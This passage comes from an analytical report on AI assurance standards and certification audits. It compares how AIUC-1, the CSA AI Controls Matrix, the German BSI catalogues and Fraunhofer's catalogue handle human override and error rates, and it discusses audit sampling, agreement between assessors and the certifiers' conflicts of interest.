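AIUC-1 does not cover consistency directly. It has no requirement to run the same input several times to see whether the output changes, so an inconsistent agent could pass a test that ran each case once.

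### Human override in AIUC-1 is optional

Two requirements come closest to human override. Under C007, a company sets up alerts that flag high-risk outputs for human review. Under C009, it gives users a way to pause, stop or redirect the system and to report problems. AIUC's mapping of the standard to the FSB's proposed practices lists both as optional.

Even if a company selects C007, the only core measures are defining high-risk outputs and detecting them automatically. Assigning reviewers, tracking their response times and recording their decisions are supplemental. A company could therefore flag a risky output without an agreed process for the person who receives the alert to follow.

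C009 concerns a system's users, who may not be the people responsible for overseeing it. If the insurer's agent chats with claimants, they are its users. A claimant could stop the conversation or complain about the answer, but C009 would not give a claims handler the power to reverse the refusal of her claim.

Some core measures could help with shutdown. The failure plans under E002 and E003 must assign immediate steps to named staff, and AIUC gives the ability to freeze the system as an example. However, a written plan does not show that the freeze works. The plans also cover serious incidents, and a wrong refusal worth €200 may matter a great deal to a customer without counting as "substantial customer financial loss".

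AIUC's advice to the FSB is more demanding than its standard. AIUC recommends that staff at financial institutions be able to pause or restrict an agent, and that the institutions test whether this works. It also suggests tracking how long an institution takes to detect, contain and reverse erroneous actions. The insurer could base a useful override metric on this, such as the time between discovering a faulty batch of refusals and correcting the last one.

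AIUC lists evidence that a company could offer under the FSB's proposed practice on human oversight, including C007, C009, human approval of sensitive actions, and detailed records of what an agent did. Every item is either an optional requirement or a supplemental measure, so the insurer's customers can't tell from a certificate whether anyone can overrule the agent.

AIUC could make override compulsory for agents that deny people money or services and keep it optional for the rest. Optional requirements are reasonable for low-risk agents because they let a company spend its effort where errors matter. An agent that suggests meeting times, for example, may not need a reviewer, and requiring one would waste money.

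The distinction will matter to more buyers as AIUC-1 spreads. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, now lets certified organisations display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The British standards body BSI audits companies' operational controls for the certification. In October, the accountants' institute that publishes the SOC 2 criteria joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

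Anyone who relies on an AIUC certificate should ask which optional requirements the company selected and which release of the standard it followed. AIUC changes the standard during the year, so two certificates issued a year apart may be based on different requirements. In early 2026, for example, it merged two requirements into others. AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it both helps companies meet the standard and runs the technical tests.

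### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also has a catalogue for AI systems that run in the cloud, the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). The CSA released it in July 2025, and it had 243 control objectives by that autumn. Version 1.1 has 247 in 18 domains, along with materials for assessment and audit, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

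The AI Controls Matrix extends the CSA's older cloud security catalogue, and most of its domains reflect that origin. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* lists domains such as encryption, datacenter security, logging and supply chain management. Model security is the domain most obviously specific to AI. None of the listed domains is named after human oversight or wrong outputs, although individual controls may still address them.

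The CSA's own descriptions of the matrix differ on human oversight. The CSA's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* includes reliable performance and meaningful human oversight among the attributes of trustworthy AI. Its *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix* names "Human Oversight & Control" as a domain, which does not match Resilient Cyber's list. Elsewhere, the CSA treats human oversight as a subject of the EU AI Act and presents the matrix as the source of the security controls that the Act lacks.

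The last description fits the list of domains best. The insurer could use the matrix to check how a cloud provider protects the claims model and its data. An auditor cannot check a statement that trustworthy AI is reliable, so before relying on the matrix for override or error rates, the insurer should find the specific control and see whether it requires a test, a named person or only a policy.

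### German catalogues for cloud services, finance and general use

The *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is one of the earliest AI catalogues. It was published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which shares its initials with the British standards body. It covers cloud services that use standard machine learning methods and improve through training data, and it sets baseline criteria that independent auditors can check. The catalogue predates ChatGPT, so an insurer that buys a service based on a language model should check how well the criteria fit that service.

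BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) adds criteria for AI to C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. It covers seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The criteria apply throughout development, testing, validation and operation. AIC4 is closer to the insurer's problem than ISO/IEC 27001 or SP 800-53 because it has separate areas for performance and reliability, but it has none for human oversight. AIC4 evaluates the provider's service, so the insurer would still have to measure the error rate on its own claims.

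The CSA reports 85% "No Gap" coverage between AIC4 and the AI Controls Matrix. This suggests that a provider that meets one catalogue already meets much of the other, but the figure doesn't show which criteria make up the remaining 15%. If these are mostly criteria on performance and reliability, accepting the matrix in place of AIC4 would leave the insurer without the criteria it needs.

BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), a newer German catalogue, is a better match for an insurer. It is for banks and insurers across the EU and supports their work on the AI Act. It gives criteria for testing AI systems and suggests methods and tools for examining documents or testing the system itself.

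According to the consultancy iason, this catalogue has ten dimensions, including performance, which includes functional correctness and reliability, and monitoring, which includes tracking performance over time. Users start with a questionnaire that adapts the evaluation to the system and its risks. They can do the assessment themselves or have an outside auditor do it.

The general assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, treats reliability and "autonomy and control" as two of six dimensions of trustworthy AI. For each relevant risk, an organisation using the catalogue sets a target, chooses criteria for judging whether the system meets it, documents its measures, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The insurer might set a target of fewer than 5% wrong decisions, give its sample results as evidence, and explain why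 handlers review refusals but not small payments.

This method makes an organisation justify its figures, which a simple checklist does not. The assessor also has to judge whether 5% is a sensible target and whether the evidence supports it, so a weak target with a persuasive explanation could pass with one assessor and fail with another.

### The catalogues compared

The table shows what each catalogue offers on override, error rates and measured reliability. For the AI Controls Matrix, AIC4 and the German finance catalogue, it compares the subjects of their domains, areas or dimensions. An organisation would need to read the individual criteria before claiming to meet them.

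| Catalogue | Human override | Error rate | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Controls Framework | Two people must confirm AI-generated evidence before the organisation acts solely on it. Other controls cover escalation and a kill switch. | A safety test against the organisation's own risk tolerance, with no set error rate. | A demonstration that the system can fail safely, with no set reliability figure. |
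| AIUC-1 | Optional. Companies can choose to flag outputs for review and let users stop the system. | Outside tests for hallucinations every three months, with no pass mark. | Outside tests of tool calls every three months, with no pass mark and no test of consistency. |
| AI Controls Matrix | No listed domain is devoted to it. | No listed domain is devoted to it. | A stated aim of trustworthy AI, but no listed domain is devoted to it. |
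| AIC4 | Not one of the seven areas. | Performance and functionality is one of the areas. | Reliability is one of the areas. |
| German finance catalogue | Not part of the performance or monitoring dimension. | The performance dimension includes functional correctness. | The performance dimension includes reliability, and another dimension covers monitoring. |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | The organisation justifies how it divides control between people and the system. | The organisation sets a target and gives evidence that the system meets it. | The organisation sets a target and gives evidence that the system meets it. |

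## How can an auditor check these controls?

An auditor can quickly confirm that the insurer has an override policy and a plan for monitoring errors. Finding out whether they worked over the past year is much harder, because the auditor needs independent people to judge some of that year's claims again. The rules for certifying AI management systems allow this work but do not clearly require it.

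### Existence, design and operation

A control can exist on paper but be badly designed, and a well-designed control can fail because staff stop using it. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, therefore requires auditors to test a control's design separately from its operation. The insurer's auditor likewise needs different evidence to show that a control exists, that it is well designed and that staff use it.

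| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence on human override | Evidence on error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | An approved override policy that names who can do what | A monitoring plan that defines an error, the sample and the threshold |
| Is it well designed? | A drill that the auditor watches | An error rate that the auditor recalculates from the individual judgements |
| Did it work over the period? | A year's override log, compared with the claim files | A sample of the year's claims that independent people have judged |

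A certification audit under ISO/IEC 42001 also starts with documents and then checks practice. NABCB, the Indian board that accredits certification bodies, reproduces the rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In stage 1, auditors study how the organisation designed its management system. In stage 2, they check whether the system works and whether staff follow the organisation's policies. They return for smaller audits in the next two years and for a full one in the third.

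Auditors gather evidence by interviewing people, watching them work and reading records. NIST also has assessors examine, interview and test, and calls for a representative sample even at its basic level of coverage.

### Checking the override log

A drill shows that staff can override the system on a day they have prepared for. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, auditors agree visit dates with the client in advance and can come at short notice only in special cases, such as to investigate a complaint. The insurer's auditor can make the drill more realistic by choosing the claims and the fault on the day.

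The log covers the rest of the year, but a handler's name beside a decision doesn't show that she reviewed it. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. Auditors look at how the reviewer investigated significant differences and what she concluded, and they don't rely on management's word alone.

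The insurer's handlers review about 24,000 refusals a year. The auditor could take a sample of these refusals and check whether the handler opened the surveyor's report, how long she spent on the file, and whether her reasons match the evidence. The sample should include both refusals that handlers approved and refusals they overrode.

The auditor also has to sample in both directions. Checking log entries against the claim files can reveal wrong entries, but the auditor can find unlogged overrides only by starting from the files. The model override control specifies 20 files for this second check. If the log lacks 5% of all overrides, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 20 overrides will include none of the missing ones. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to check 59. A sample of 20 is enough to expose a log that staff badly neglect, but not one with occasional gaps.

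### Checking the error rate

Suppose the insurer reports 144 errors in the year's 3,600 randomly sampled claims, or 4%. The auditor can recalculate this figure from the handlers' individual judgements, which would reveal a missing month, an arithmetic mistake, or difficult claims dropped from the sample. But if the handlers misread the policy, the recalculated rate will be just as wrong, because it relies on the same judgements.

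To find such mistakes, the auditor needs experienced handlers from outside the company to judge some of the 3,456 claims that the insurer counted as correct. If they check 200 and find no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the 3,456 were wrong. However, 1.5% would be about 51 more errors, which would raise the sample's error rate to 5.4%, above the insurer's limit of 5%. If they check 400 and find no errors, the highest plausible error rate falls to 4.7%, before allowing for chance in the original sampling.

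Judging 400 claims at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours. Few certification visits could allow that much time, so the insurer would probably have to commission the work separately and give the auditors the results.

The insurer might also refuse access to the claim files, which contain medical and financial details. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, the certification body must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without the files. If it can't, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access. An auditor who accepts a summary instead can't check the handlers' judgements or the override log.

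### How far do assessors agree?

Two assessors may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Bhaladhare (2026) measured how often this happened. The thesis's library of 30 controls comes mainly from ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a list of security risks for language models. Bhaladhare wrote evidence for three invented organisations: an employer with a public HR chatbot, a large company with an internal help desk, and a bank with a financial advice tool.

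Two people scored every control at each organisation from 0 to 5, making 90 assessments each. One was a graduate student who had done security audits in academic research, and the other was a professional with experience of compliance audits. They gave the same score in 65 of the 90 assessments (72.2%) and differed by more than one point in only two. A language model scored the same controls and came within half a point of the two people's average in 73 assessments (81.1%).

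The model's figure looks better than the human one partly because the model's test was easier. If one person gave a control a 3 and the other gave it a 4, they disagreed, but the model counted as agreeing with them if it gave either score. On the 65 controls where the two people agreed, the model may have matched them on as few as 48 (74%).

Some agreement also occurs by chance, and the thesis does not correct for this. At the bank, the professional gave a 4 to 22 of the 30 controls and the student gave a 4 to 16. If they had each distributed these same scores at random among the controls, they would still have agreed on about 46% of the controls. The model's scores for the bank are unclear. The thesis reports in one place that the model gave 29 controls a 4 and one a 5, but elsewhere that the model gave three controls a 1.

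Real auditors would probably agree less often than the two assessors, who both knew Bhaladhare, saw the range of scores each control was meant to receive, and worked from the same documents. Auditors at the insurer would choose which claims to review, interview different handlers and have no expected scores.

The disagreements with the model are more informative than the percentages. For two controls at the first organisation, on privacy and on testing against attacks, the only evidence submitted was an unsupported statement that the work had been done. Both people gave these controls a 3, while the model gave them a 1. Bhaladhare treats this as a sign that the model was too strict, but the model's scores fit better with the Center for Audit Quality's advice not to rely on management's word alone.

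The assessors also gave scores of 5 without evidence from enough periods. A 5 required evidence of improvement over several periods, but Bhaladhare's documents described only one month. The professional gave a 5 to two of the bank's controls, and the student gave a 5 to six. The model and one of the people gave a 5 to the bank's control on human oversight. An auditor could make the same mistake at the insurer by treating one successful drill as proof that the override worked all year.

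Precise criteria should reduce disagreement between auditors. Two auditors who disagree about whether oversight is "mature" should seldom disagree about whether every stop in the past quarter took less than a minute.

### What one manufacturer had to document

The 2026 case study *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* shows what evidence Clone Systems, a manufacturer in Cyprus, needed for a security monitoring product that can respond to attacks by itself. Six of the company's engineers identified 30 risks and matched them to 65 controls, ten of them from the AI domain of the Secure Controls Framework.

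The team could use exported settings, login records and screenshots as evidence for ordinary login security. For the AI component, it needed logs of the model's decisions and records of human approvals, as well as the kill-switch test, rollback plan and limit on unattended actions mentioned earlier.

Most of the gaps were in the paperwork rather than the controls. The team found much the same when it rehearsed the required reporting of vulnerabilities. It could trace an invented flaw through the product well within the 24-hour deadline, but only one person had an account on the reporting portal, and nobody had written a template for notifying customers.

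This may not be typical, because the manufacturer wrote the case study, which covers only one product, and no outside auditor examined the evidence. A team that checks its own work may also find missing documents more easily than weak controls. An undocumented override at the insurer might work perfectly, but an auditor could not tell whether it had worked in March.

Compliance software can make the opposite problem worse by producing more paperwork than the evidence justifies. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, examine platforms that link similar questions from different standards. When a user answers one question, the platform copies the answer and its supporting document to all the linked ones. If an organisation follows *F* standards and each question has on average *k* links for each additional standard, one answer supports about

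1 + *k*(*F* − 1)

claims. With four standards and three links, that makes ten claims from one person's answer.

A user might upload a security scan that covered only one of a product's three components, and the platform would attach it to every linked claim. At the insurer, one "yes" about human override could appear under four standards, all supported by the same policy document. The auditor should therefore count the separate pieces of evidence, not the claims. Kekatos and colleagues inspected how the software works but did not measure how often users make such mistakes. They compared 13 platforms and rated two as the most exposed, including the one in the case study. Some of the researchers help to develop those two platforms.

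### A framework for outside assurance

An auditor who reads only documents may miss what the people who use a system know about it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process in which outside assessors interview everyone from senior managers to users and affected people, and collect data, code and test results. They then rate both how the organisation built the system and the quality of the result, on a four-level scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". They can also conclude in their final report that they did not have enough access to judge.

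The researchers tried the process on two real systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people involved with it. They also presented the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

The interviews revealed problems that an error rate would not show. The private firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen using AI, and had not adequately consulted the staff who were supposed to use it. The staff received it badly, and the firm never put it into use. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people in need but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what both teams remembered, so an auditor has good reason to visit early and ask for records made at the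 time.

The experts thought the framework was comprehensive and expected trained assessors to find it usable. Some warned that different assessors could reach different judgments about the same system. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for an outside assessment.

These results are encouraging about interviews but show little about whether the process improves AI systems. The researchers did not collect either system's data or performance figures, so they did not really test the part of the framework that rates outcomes. The firm had already retired its tool, and the experts came from the researchers' own networks. PwC, an accounting firm that could sell this kind of assurance, sponsored the centre that helped fund the work.

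The insurer's auditor could still interview the handlers. They can say whether they have time to read the files and what happens when they override too often, which the log may not show.

### Can management system auditors judge error statistics?

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to ensure that certification bodies have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop or use AI, according to ISO (2025). Each auditor needs university-level education or training, four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems. They also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems.

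Every member of the audit team must be able to apply knowledge of "monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation", and the team as a whole must know about data science, machine learning, data quality and bias. That should include some statistics, but none of the competence clauses in NABCB's checklist mentions it. An auditor could therefore qualify without knowing that 12 errors in a sample of 300 claims (4%) are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 7%.

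Many of the auditors come from information security. Until the end of 2027, someone can qualify to lead an audit team through experience of three audits under ISO/IEC 27001 instead of ISO/IEC 42001. Such an auditor will know how to test access rights and logs but may never have checked an error rate.

If the auditors lack the expertise to check these controls, the certification body can add a technical expert to the team, such as a statistician or an experienced claims handler. The expert advises the team but cannot act as an auditor. The certification body decides what expertise each audit needs, and a body that brings a statistician will probably charge more than a competitor that doesn't.

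If the insurer has set a target for its error rate, auditors have a strong reason to look at the figures, because the standard requires them to determine whether the insurer has achieved the objectives of its AI management system.

A management system auditor can do much of this work without advanced statistics. She can confirm that software picked the claims at random, that two handlers judged each one separately, and that the report includes every month. She can also start from complaints, because the team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. But she needs help to decide whether the sample supports the claimed error rate and whether the handlers judged the claims correctly.

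### Who pays the auditor?

The insurer chooses and pays its certification body, so the body has a reason to keep the insurer as a client. The ISO rules limit some of the resulting conflicts, although the client still pays the fee. A certification body cannot carry out internal audits for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients or consult for them on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Someone other than the auditors must decide whether to grant the certificate. The body must also show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

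AIUC-1 has a more concentrated conflict of interest. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor picks the auditor, who collects evidence and writes the report. The security commentator Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

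AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC has to pay if it certifies an unsafe agent that causes losses. This is a better safeguard than most certification bodies can offer, since those bodies normally lose only their reputation when a client's system fails.

But the safeguard covers only losses that lead to an insurance claim. If an agent sends €50,000 to the wrong account, the company using it may claim on its policy. If the agent wrongly refuses a family €2,000 for a flooded kitchen and they don't complain, the company saves money and AIUC pays nothing. The founders' incentive is also weaker if a certified company doesn't buy the insurance or AIUC passes much of the risk to other insurers.

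A buyer can reduce its dependence on either kind of certificate. Zeltser recommends asking which agent, model versions and tools the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly test results, because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit. A corporate client of the insurer could also choose the outside handlers who judge the sample of claims. The insurer could still pay them, as long as it had no say in whether they worked on the next audit.
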